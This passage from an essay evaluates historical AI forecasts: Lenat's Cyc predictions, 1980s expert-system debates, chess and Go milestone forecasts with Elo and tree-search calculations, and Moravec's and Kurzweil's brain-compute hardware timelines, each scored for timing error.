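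In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Lenat argued that statistics about words can't settle such cases, but that they are trivial for a program that knows a few things about police and demonstrators. He concluded that people would have to enter the first large body of knowledge by hand, and that the program could then learn more by reading. This forecast extended the current paradigm, but it led Lenat to predict a jump, because he expected learning to speed up once Cyc had a critical mass of knowledge.

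In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described working through encyclopedia articles, entering first the facts in each article and then the facts its writer had assumed every reader knew. The writer of a short article on coke, the fuel, assumed readers knew that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that people make it because it is worth more than the coal it is made from. Other passages needed many more facts. Someone who reads that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened will infer that Wellington was still alive and heard the news. To explain why he would have heard, the team entered facts about how news of famous people spreads, and then a hierarchy of human motives.

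They also estimated that representing a one-volume encyclopedia would take 150 person-years. Such an encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and they assumed that each person would represent one paragraph a day, 200 days a year. In 1985 each article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles, only one in ten would require a new entry. They allowed roughly a decade, and said they would rethink the whole project if, after a few years, they were not close to representing one article of each of about 400 types.

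Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc needed varied widely. The IT History Society reports that in 1986 Lenat expected to need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, though other accounts of this estimate give at least 1,000 person-years. A 1990 progress report, *Cyc*, describes a target of about 100 million axioms (individual facts and rules). In 1995 Lenat wrote that the plan had been to enter a million axioms by hand and then have the program start learning from text in the mid-1990s. By then the team had entered about a million, which took a person-century. He recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had started with "little chance of success", but he now had very high hopes for the next ten years.

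These counts are hard to compare, because a single rule that most professions don't overlap can replace a million rules like "Doctors are rarely plumbers". Lenat therefore called the exact number a red herring. That is a reasonable point about engineering, but it weakens the forecast. If nobody can say how much knowledge makes a critical mass, then when the program fails to start learning, someone can always say it needs more knowledge.

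Cyc eventually grew to about 30 million assertions, at a cost of $200 million and 2,000 person-years, according to Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*. Liu found that Lenat had repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough, which never came. In 2021 Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) still described a team "painstakingly" formalising rules, 35 years into the project. There are kinder verdicts. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus, who credits Cyc with the first demonstration that symbolic methods can capture a significant part of common sense. But this concerns how much knowledge people managed to enter, and Lenat's forecast was about what the program would then learn for itself. (The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later disagreed about Cyc's approach.)

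Computers eventually learned by reading, but with the statistics that Lenat had ruled out. By about 2020, large language models could handle most sentences like the one about the police. Lenat had made a similar argument against deep learning in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). He said playing Go well was very different from holding long conversations that lead people to make decisions about human life, and he thought deep learning would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. Within seven years, millions of people were having long conversations with chatbots, including conversations about their health, and the chatbots had learned to converse without a store of rules like Cyc's.

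### The sceptics inside the field

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a 1984 panel about whether the boom would end badly. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for 1989, in which the Fifth Generation fails, every AI start-up closes and funding disappears. He called this an "AI Winter", a term already in use, but thought even a milder version was unlikely. A milder version followed. Sales of specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, the US military's research agency DARPA cut its AI spending soon afterwards, and many expert-system companies closed.

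John McDermott, who built R1, was more optimistic. When someone in the audience complained that R1 was becoming "ancient history" and asked for other successes, McDermott named several systems but didn't know how much money they saved. He predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years, and Digital had 40 systems in 1988, which supports that prediction. He also expected disappointed customers to become better informed and keep funding research, but that was too hopeful.

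These forecasts were mostly about money and adoption, but B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University made a technical criticism. He objected to people who saw a few systems work and concluded that 30,000 rules or a faster machine would solve the remaining problems. He thought the field had weak theories of knowledge and even weaker theories of how to use it. The Cyc project later tested the opposing view severely, and its 30 million assertions were not enough.

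Roger Schank, also of Yale, admitted to a bad forecast of his own. When a colleague told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it all in ten years, but he now thought fifty might not be enough. In the 1984 *Fortune* article, he and Minsky argued that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming. This was a new-paradigm argument, but they did not say what the breakthroughs would be.

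### The critics who named a successor

Two other groups did name a replacement for hand-written rules. One group, the connectionists, drew on the 1986 work of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, whose training method works backwards from a network's errors to calculate how to adjust each connection. Connectionists thought that knowledge could be spread across many connections and learned from examples instead of written down as rules. They were right about the method. Networks were reading handwritten digits by 1989 and bank cheques in the 1990s, but they became the dominant method only after 2012, 26 years after the paper. The paper set no deadline, so it made no timing error, but anyone who took it to mean that networks would soon replace hand-written rules would have been disappointed.

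Brooks, then at MIT, proposed starting with robots. Most robots of the time built a detailed internal model of their surroundings and planned each action from it. Brooks instead gave his robots layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, which connected sensors to motors fairly directly. He argued that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and react well, and comparatively little time after that to produce language and reasoning, so reasoning should be fairly simple once a machine can sense and act.

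His approach led to useful machines, and the company he co-founded began selling the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner in 2002. But it did not lead to language or expert knowledge. Those came from networks without bodies that learned from text, so the order in which these abilities evolved was a poor guide to the order in which engineers would build them.

### The scores

| Forecast | Style | Timing error | Was the mechanism right? | Precision |
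|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation planners, 1981: intelligent computers within ten years | Paradigm extrapolation | 31 years, if ChatGPT counts | No | Poor |
| John McDermott, 1984: many more expert systems in use within a few years | Paradigm extrapolation | About zero | Yes | Moderate |
| Lenat, as recalled in 1995: a million axioms allow learning from text from the mid-1990s | Paradigm extrapolation leading to a jump argument | At least 30 years for Cyc, about 25 for any program | No | Moderate |
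| Minsky and Schank, 1984: major advances await new programming ideas | New-paradigm argument | No date | Partly, since the advance came from training networks | Poor |
| Connectionists, 1986: networks can learn what others write as rules | New-paradigm argument | No date | Yes | Poor |
| Brooks, late 1980s: reasoning is fairly simple once machines can sense and act | New-paradigm argument | No date | No, for language and expert knowledge | Moderate |

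None of these forecasters gave a probability, so their forecasts can't be given Brier scores. John McDermott's forecast had the most accurate timing, but it was also the least ambitious, since companies were already building the systems he expected. On general intelligence, predicting "not yet" was again more accurate than any dated forecast. The connectionists' forecasts about the method were better than "not yet", but an investor who backed them in 1986 would have had to wait about 25 years for the method to succeed.

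## Chess and Go

Forecasts about chess and Go are easier to score than forecasts about conversation or general intelligence, because people disagree less about when a machine has succeeded. Players have had numerical ratings or ranks for decades, programs competed on similar scales, and the dates of the decisive matches are known. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016.

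Chess programs used the same basic method from the 1950s until Deep Blue, while Go programs changed method twice in the decade before AlphaGo's win. Comparing the two games therefore shows how extrapolation performs with and without a change of method.

### Ratings

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who designed the system. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, explains that it rests on one idea: the difference between two ratings fixes the share of the points that each player should expect to score. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected share is

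E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system, two chess players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent is expected to score 76%, and one rated 400 points higher, 91%. Players who score more than expected gain rating points, and those who score less usually lose some. A rating of 2200 is roughly master level, grandmasters need 2500, and Kasparov's peak was 2851.

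The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, or 58% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points. But six games are too few for a reliable estimate. Regan instead used a later, stronger program to judge the moves, and rated Deep Blue's play in the match at 2850, give or take 190. Levy (1997) concluded that Deep Blue belonged among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. So 1997 is the right date for a computer beating the champion in a match, but it may be a little early for a computer being better than every human.

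### How chess programs chose moves

A chess program looks ahead through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. Each move by one side is called a ply. At the end of each sequence, the program scores the position, mostly by counting pieces and adjusting for factors such as king safety. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move.

According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), a typical chess position offers 38 moves, so looking one move further ahead (one ply) multiplies the number of positions to search by 38. Alpha-beta pruning reduces that factor to about six. If a program has already found a better move and then sees that moving its knight would lose the queen to one particular reply, it can skip the other replies to the knight move.

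Hsu and colleagues describe two camps of chess programmers. The emulation camp wanted computers to play as people do, perhaps by reasoning explicitly about a few good moves, while the engineering camp cared only about what worked on a computer. The engineers took the lead in the 1970s, after programmers noticed that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points. From then on, anyone with a faster computer could expect a stronger program, and chess strength could be forecast from hardware.

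### Forty years of chess forecasts

In 1957, Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. They were thirty years too early, and Simon later acknowledged being off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. They were right that a program searching through moves could win, but they expected progress to come from heuristics like those people use, whereas Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second.

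In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls beating the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly chess game at a party in 1968, when Levy was Scottish champion. McCarthy then predicted that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who earned £895 a year, bet £500 that it wouldn't. Papert, who joined the bet later, first offered to shorten the deadline to five years. Levy won the bet in 1978, though he lost one game to the program Chess 4.7. The machine Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989, eleven years after McCarthy's deadline.

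Levy's own views changed during the 1970s. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* recounts that in 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". The next year a program surprised him by sacrificing a piece for a positional advantage. After the 1978 match, Levy (1978) wrote that the world champion might well be a computer "within a decade or two". By 1979 he was sure it would happen, because computers might soon be a hundred thousand or a million times faster. He regretted this, and would have preferred a program that examined few moves but did so intelligently.

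He then forecast a date in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986), but two accounts differ on what it was. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* (2016), Levy recalled having forecast 1997, which would be exactly right. An online discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), includes a summary of a book Levy co-wrote, which says that in 1986 he extended a graph of program ratings from 1967 to 1985 and arrived at 1994. Levy may have given both dates for different purposes, but the 1993 account deserves more trust because it was written before anyone knew the answer.

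Other people mostly guessed when a computer would beat the world chess champion. At the 1982 North American Computer Chess Championship, the organiser Monroe Newborn said five years and the tournament director Michael Valvo said ten. Kathe and Dan Spracklen, who wrote a popular program for home computers, said fifteen, which was exactly right. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, said more than twenty, and some people said never. The most common answer was around 2000, which was three years late. In 1984, a panel of experts could not agree whether it would ever happen, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

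Chess champions were no better than programmers at forecasting computer chess. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered, "No way." The computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

In the largest survey, at the 1989 world championship for computers, 43 programmers and strong players named the year they expected a computer to beat the human world champion. Whitley reports a median of about 2000 and a mean of 2005, excluding anyone who said never. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought's chip, said 1994, and Levy said 2014. Levy's earlier graph was three years too early, while his own later judgment was seventeen years too late. This is a small test but an unusually fair one, because the same person answered the same question both times and had more information the second time.

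### Forecasting from search speed

Chess forecasters could extrapolate in two ways. They could extend the trend in computers' ratings over time, or estimate how much stronger a faster computer would play. Levy's 1997 paper compared people's guesses with both.

Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, put the best chess programs at just above 1600 in 1974 and at 2203 in September 1983, a gain of about 67 points a year. Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, was rated 2780 when he retired. At 67 points a year, a program would gain the remaining 577 in 8.6 years and reach Fischer's level in 1992. This calculation uses only figures that Levy published in 1984, and its date is five years before Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. If Deep Blue played at about 2850, the actual pace after 1983 was closer to 46 points a year. Kurzweil also extended the rating curve, in a book published in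 1990, and his forecast of 1998 was one year late.

Thompson had Belle play against versions of itself that searched to different depths, and Regan reports a gain of about 200 rating points for each extra ply. If searching one ply deeper takes six times as much work, it requires log₂ 6, or about 2.6, doublings of speed, so each doubling is worth 200 / 2.6, or about 77 points.

Hsu and colleagues used this method to forecast the rating of Deep Thought's successor. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and had an official rating of 2552, though its recent results were above 2600. They planned to make the successor at least a thousand times faster, which is about ten doublings. At 77 points per doubling, the added speed would raise the rating by 770 points to nearly 3400, the figure they published. They believed that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that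 with other improvements it might beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992".

But deeper searches bring smaller gains. A later experiment by Thompson and a colleague found diminishing returns beyond seven plies, and Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, used only 40 points per doubling for machines rated above 2500. Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were 267 times Deep Thought's speed, or about eight doublings:

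- at 77 points per doubling, 2552 + 8 × 77 ≈ 3170
- at 40 points per doubling, 2552 + 8 × 40 ≈ 2870

The lower estimate is close to Regan's 2850 for the match, although his margin of error is wide and American ratings differ somewhat from international ones. Hsu's team was too optimistic. Their machine took five years longer than they had hoped, ran at about a fifth of the planned speed, and probably gained about half as much from each doubling of speed as they had assumed. It still won because they had expected it to be 500 rating points stronger than Kasparov, far more than it needed.

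### The objection that speed was not enough

Several experts thought that the gains from faster search would run out before programs reached the champion's level. According to Keene's *Computer slayer* (1989), Hans Berliner, whose machine Hitech was one of the strongest of the 1980s, had predicted a computer champion within four years. A year later, after playing programs against each other, he and three colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a champion "in any foreseeable time". One of those colleagues, Murray Campbell, also co-wrote the much more hopeful article by Hsu's team.

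Robert Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, gave an example in the 1993 discussion. A pawn with no enemy pawns in its way can win the game if it advances, or be a burden if its owner has to keep defending it. Hyatt could usually tell which by looking at the board, but his program couldn't, because the answer depended on manoeuvres longer than it could search. He moved his forecast from 2000 to between 2010 and 2020.

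Hyatt's example describes a real weakness. But tactical mistakes often decide chess games between strong players, so a program that almost never makes them can still win even if it misjudges some pawns. Berliner's objection is harder to settle, since Deep Blue's designers increased both its speed and its chess knowledge. Regan observes that Deep Blue's strength was between the two projections, below what Hsu's team had promised but above what Berliner's paper had projected.

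Progress stayed fairly smooth afterwards. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program on a Swedish rating list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The largest was equal to four years, in 2008, when the list's organisers introduced faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program appeared. The list covers only programs that run on ordinary computers, so it excludes Deep Blue, which used special chips. A forecast of a sudden jump in ordinary chess software during those years would have been wrong.

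### Why Go needed other methods

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. The first player has 361 possible moves, against 20 in chess, but scoring a position was the larger difficulty for programs. Counting pieces gives a fair estimate of who is ahead in chess, whereas Go stones are all of one kind and their worth depends on the pattern around them. Levy noted that experts speak of "better shape" but cannot explain it in a form a programmer could use.

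Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer foresaw part of this in the foreword to *Computers, Chess, and Cognition*, a book for which Thompson (1990) wrote the preface. They thought the search methods used in chess would not work easily for Go, which would need an approach based more on knowledge. This was an argument for expecting a new paradigm, though they gave no date.

The first big change came in 2006, when the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search. It estimates the value of a position by playing games from it to the end with quick, largely random moves. The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

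1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves that look most worth examining.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the search tree, add it.
3. Play a fast game from there to the end.
4. Record who won at every position along the path.

One common rule for the first step picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins after that move, n is how often the program has tried it, N is the number of trials of all the moves together, and c sets how much to favour neglected moves. Suppose that c is 1, move A has won 60 of 100 games, and move B has won 5 of 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82, and B scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19. The program tries B next, because ten games say little about it. As the trials add up, the second term shrinks and the program concentrates on whichever move really does win more often. Nobody has to write down what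 good shape is.

AlphaGo kept this search and added neural networks. Irpan, who had spent two semesters researching Monte Carlo tree search, explained the system the day after DeepMind announced it in January 2016. DeepMind first trained a policy network on expert games to predict the next move, and the network was right 55% of the time. A copy of this network then improved by playing against versions of itself. During a game, AlphaGo used the original network to direct the search towards plausible moves, because it did this better than the improved copy. A separate value network learned to estimate from a position alone who would win if both sides played like the improved copy. AlphaGo combined this estimate with the results of fast games played to the end.

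In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games but only 3–2 in quicker informal ones. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

### What people expected in Go

In a 1984 article, Levy forecast that no program would play Go above beginner's level by 1994. In 2016 he remembered this as a safer forecast, that no program would beat a professional by 1994, which would have been correct. He had also been telling people that a program would reach the world champion's level in about 2035, which turned out to be nineteen years too late. He reasoned that programmers could not extract knowledge from experts who were unable to put it into words. That was a sound argument against writing the knowledge into a program by hand, but the policy network learned from the experts' moves rather than their explanations.

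Eminent computer scientists also expected a long wait before computers beat the best Go players. They were asked about it in June 2012, when the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth at an event that some 33 winners of its Turing Award were due to attend. Thompson answered first. He described a similar poll on chess from around 1980, in which he thought everyone but him had been far too optimistic. He had predicted 2011, but it happened in 1997. The moderator then asked for a show of hands on Go, starting at 90 years and going down ten years at a time. Only one man raised his hand for less than ten years, and people laughed.

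The question was confusing, so the anecdote may make the experts look more foolish than they were. "Ninety years" could have meant "within 90 years" or "about 90 years from now", and the audience seems to have taken it both ways. Some of those who raised their hands at ten years may have meant ten years at most, which was right. Many people never raised a hand. Thompson had also just told them a story that warned against optimism. The show of hands suggests that few people present expected a quick win, but it isn't enough to calculate a median forecast or a timing error.

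In two well-known forecasts from 2014, Go programs were about ten years from beating the best human players. Coulom made his after his program Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap, which let the program start with four stones on the board. Irpan points out that this forecast came before December 2014, when DeepMind circulated a paper on a network that played reasonably well without search. News reports in 2016 quoted the forecast as if it were the experts' current view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that programs were gaining about one dan, or rank, a year, and might beat the champion in about a decade if this continued.

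Other forecasts were closer. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who studies game-playing programs, said it would take five years at most.

### Five years or ten from the same trend

Yamashita and Bostrom both extended a trend, but their results differed by nine years, partly because Go has two ranking scales. Amateurs one dan apart differ by roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have their own nine dan ranks, which are perhaps a third of a stone apart.

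In 2012 the program Zen held the rank of amateur 5 dan on a popular Go server, and programs had been gaining about one stone a year. The distance to the top depends on what one counts:

- Counted in stones, the best professionals were a little less than five stones stronger. In March 2012 Zen had beaten a leading professional with a four-stone handicap, which fits. At one stone a year, a program would catch up in about five years, by 2017.
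- Counted in ranks, Zen had two amateur ranks to climb, if 7 dan is the top, and then nine professional ones. At one rank a year, the eleven ranks would take until 2023.

The count in ranks is wrong because it treats each professional rank as a full stone. Each is worth a third of a stone, so nine professional ranks equal three stones, and the two amateur ranks bring the total back to five. Bostrom stated only his rate and his result, so he may have reached ten years in some other way.

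The five-year calculation should not count as a successful forecast, because it comes from people who were discussing the 2012 show of hands after AlphaGo had won and knew which scale gave the better answer. One of them admitted an uncertainty of one or two stones, which at this pace means one or two years. Yamashita's forecast counts because he made it in 2011. Someone who repeated his exercise in 2014 might well have predicted a later date, since Zen and Crazy Stone had each needed a four-stone handicap to beat a professional, two years apart, and the ranks of the best programs had been rising more slowly.

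### Whether AlphaGo left the trend

The size of AlphaGo's jump depends on the same choice of scale. In 2014 the best programs needed a four-stone handicap, equal to four years of progress at the old rate of one stone a year. AlphaGo closed that gap in two years, so the jump was about two years. Using Bostrom's figure of ten years instead of four would make it eight. Both results are below the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial, but they count progress only up to Lee's level. Each stone by which AlphaGo exceeded that level would add another year.

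AlphaGo also had far more computing power than earlier programs. Irpan reports that the version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and that training took about a month on 50 graphics processors. One programmer apparently wrote Zen. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that the old trend described small teams with modest hardware, so people should have expected faster progress once a large company became involved. He thought it wasn't obvious that AlphaGo departed from a trend adjusted for team size and hardware.

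Faster hardware during play cannot explain all of AlphaGo's improvement. Without any search, its improved policy network beat Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, in 85% of games. The best earlier network had won 11%. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo's network was about 300 points stronger than Pachi and the earlier network about 360 points weaker, a gain of about 660 points in little more than a year. Irpan attributes nearly all of this gain to self-play, because AlphaGo's network was hardly better than the earlier one at predicting experts' moves. Self-play needed computing power for training, but earlier Go programs could not have used a large cluster in this way, so both the new method and the extra hardware were necessary. Without a record of how Go strength had grown with computing power, nobody can say how much each contributed.

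By the eve of the match with Lee, forecasters had already raised AlphaGo's chances. Two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, put them at 65% and 64%, for Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.13, better than the 0.25 for saying 50%. Yudkowsky later recalled that the best forecasters had said about 20%, which would score 0.64, but the sites' overall figures aren't enough to check this. All these forecasts came after the Fan Hui result, so they are weak evidence about anyone's ability to see the change coming.

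### The scores

For chess, the milestone is Deep Blue's win in 1997. A negative timing error means that the forecast was too late.

| Chess forecast | Style | Timing error | Was the mechanism right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: by 1967 | Paradigm extrapolation | 30 years | Partly: search, but not of a human kind |
| Levy, 1978: within a decade or two | Paradigm extrapolation | 4 years, from the midpoint | Yes |
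| Newborn, 1982: 1987 | Guess | 10 years | None stated |
| Valvo, 1982: 1992 | Guess | 5 years | None stated |
| The Spracklens, 1982: 1997 | Guess | 0 | None stated |
| Most common view, 1982: about 2000 | Guess | −3 years | None stated |
| Thompson, 1982: after 2002 | Guess | Beyond −5 years | None stated |
| Levy, 1986: 1994, or 1997 as he recalled | Trend extrapolation | 3 years, or 0 | Yes, brute force |
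| Berliner, 1989: by 1993 | Guess | 4 years | None stated |
| Median of 43 people, 1989: about 2000 | Guess | −3 years | None stated |
| Levy, 1989: 2014 | Guess | −17 years | None stated |
| Kurzweil, 1990: 1998 | Trend extrapolation | −1 year | None needed |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990: perhaps 1992 | Paradigm extrapolation | 5 years | Yes |
| Berliner and colleagues, 1990: depth alone will not suffice | Limits argument | No date | Unclear, since Deep Blue gained knowledge too |
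| Hyatt, 1993: 2010–2020 | Limits argument | −18 years, from the midpoint | No |

The Go milestone is AlphaGo's win over Lee in 2016. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in 2017, and using that match instead would change the error of every Go forecast by one year.

| Go forecast | Style | Timing error | Was the mechanism right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsland and Schaeffer, 1990: Go needs knowledge more than search | New-paradigm argument | No date | Partly: networks learned the knowledge, and search remained |
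| Levy, before 2016: about 2035 | Limits argument | −19 years | No |
| Yamashita, 2011: 2015 | Trend extrapolation | 1 year | None needed |
| Coulom, 2014: about 2024 | Guess | −8 years | None stated |
| Bostrom, 2014: about 2024 | Trend extrapolation | −8 years | None needed |
| Bowling, 2015: by 2020 | Guess | Correct as an upper limit | None stated |

Nearly all of these forecasts are precise enough to score, which is rare for AI forecasts. In chess, the people who extended the rating curve in the 1980s missed by three years at most. The median guess was just as accurate, but several prominent experts did much worse. Hsu's team were right about the method, but their two-year forecast was off by more than four years because they were also predicting their own engineering schedule.

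In Go, the method changed, but the trend was still a reasonable guide for forecasters who measured the remaining gap in handicap stones. The largest error was Simon and Newell's chess forecast, which was thirty years too early. In both games, the worst of the forecasts that were too late came from experts who correctly saw what programs couldn't do, but assumed that a program would need that ability to win or that a programmer would have to write it by hand.

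## Forecasts from computing power and the brain

Chess programmers could convert computing speed into rating points because they had measured how much each doubling of speed raised a program's rating. Nobody had such a measurement for general intelligence, so several forecasters took the human brain as the target and estimated when computers would match its processing power. Their forecasts extend the trend in hardware and mostly don't specify a method. Someone who expected hand-written rules to produce human-level AI could use the same curve as someone who expected neural networks to do it.

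The forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs each second, projects how many a given sum of money will buy in future, and reads off the year when the two figures meet. If the brain performs B operations a second, $1,000 buys C today, and that amount doubles every T years, the wait in years is

T × log₂(B / C)

The result is the date by which the hardware should be available. Human-level AI could arrive by then only if researchers also know how to program the machine.

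### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each reports edges or motion in one patch of the image about ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each report. Matching the retina therefore takes

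1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share. If Kasparov could apply only one part in 3,000, the same match would imply that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second.

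The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure. He didn't think anyone would use a $20 million machine to do one person's job, so he asked when $1,000 would buy enough power. Computing per dollar had doubled every 24 months after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Suppose $1,000 bought 100 MIPS in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes a millionfold improvement, which is 20 doublings, and the date depends on the pace:

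| Doubling time | Hardware date | Delay if the brain needs ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2018 | 3.3 years |
| 18 months | 2028 | 5.0 years |
| 24 months | 2038 | 6.6 years |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only a few years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. The assumed pace of doubling matters much more. Moravec forecast that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s, and thought the pace he assumed would make humanlike robots possible before the middle of the century.

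The hardware forecast was roughly right. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ standard arithmetic operations a second, or 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000. That is half of Moravec's target, though the comparison is loose because an arithmetic operation is not quite the same as an instruction.

Moravec also noticed that programs for reading print and recognising speech relied more on learning as computers grew faster. He expected large computers at a factory to process the training data and robots to receive copies of the result. Companies now train and distribute AI models in much this way. In *ROBOT* (1998), he also attributed progress in computer chess to a handful of good ideas and especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

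But he was wrong about the economics. Companies did build very expensive machines for AI, because one trained model can serve millions of people. Supercomputers also passed his brain estimate in the 2000s, as he had expected, without producing human-level AI. An earlier forecast had failed for the same reason. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recounts that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that level, and human-level AI to follow, in about 2010. Supercomputers reached that level early. By Moravec's own figures, they were doing a few trillion operations a second in 1998, so at the pace of the time they needed only another year or two.

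### Kurzweil's faster curve

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Computers should take nearly eight years longer to reach the higher figure if their power doubles every year, and fifteen years longer if it doubles every two years. Kurzweil still expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023, because he thought the doublings would keep getting faster. He forecast human-level AI for 2029.

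The graphics card of 2022 fell short of Kurzweil's hardware forecast by a factor of about 400. Neural networks can use less precise arithmetic, which such cards perform several times faster, but that doesn't close the gap. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) estimates that the computing power available for the same money is growing 35–60% a year, which means it doubles every 18 to 28 months. Progress has slowed since the late 1990s instead of speeding up.

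Luu, a programmer who graded the records of well-known futurists, traces the mistake to how Kurzweil fitted his curve. Kurzweil appears to have fitted a cubic, a curve that bends, to data on mostly silicon chips plus one much older machine. The old point pulled the left end of the curve down, which made the right end rise steeply. Engineers at the time already expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed. According to Luu, this was well known enough to be taught in undergraduate classes, but a curve fitted to past data doesn't reflect it.

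Yudkowsky raised a different objection with Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004. Kurzweil's curve continued smoothly for decades after machines matched people, and Yudkowsky asked why it would if machines that thought thousands of times faster than people were designing the chips by then. Kurzweil answered that the machines' research was exactly what would keep Moore's law on track. Nobody can test that answer yet, but it requires the machines to be just productive enough to preserve the old curve.

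### 86% or 7% correct

Kurzweil's supporters often say that 86% of his predictions have come true. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis explained the figure by saying that, of 147 predictions, 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited, as it stood when he wrote, and found that 7% of the predictions were correct.

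Counting near misses explains little of the difference, since without them Diamandis's figure is still 78%. Most of it must come from how the judges read the predictions and which statements they counted. For example, Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. This could count as correct if the test is whether dictation software worked in 2009, but it is wrong if the test is whether most people used it for most of their writing. Splitting predictions also changes the score. If four of a forecast's five parts come true, it counts as four successes out of five when split, but can count as a single failure when judged whole. Forecasters are also a poor choice to judge their own predictions, and the 86% began as Kurzweil's own claim.

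Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the study of AI forecasts discussed earlier, tried to reduce this problem by asking volunteers to judge the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book. Their judgments of the predictions for 2009 were split roughly evenly between right and wrong, and they judged more than half of those for 2019 to be clearly false. These results deserve more weight than either extreme because they average many readers' judgments, though people who volunteer may not be typical readers. The results also suggest that Kurzweil was less accurate twenty years ahead than ten.

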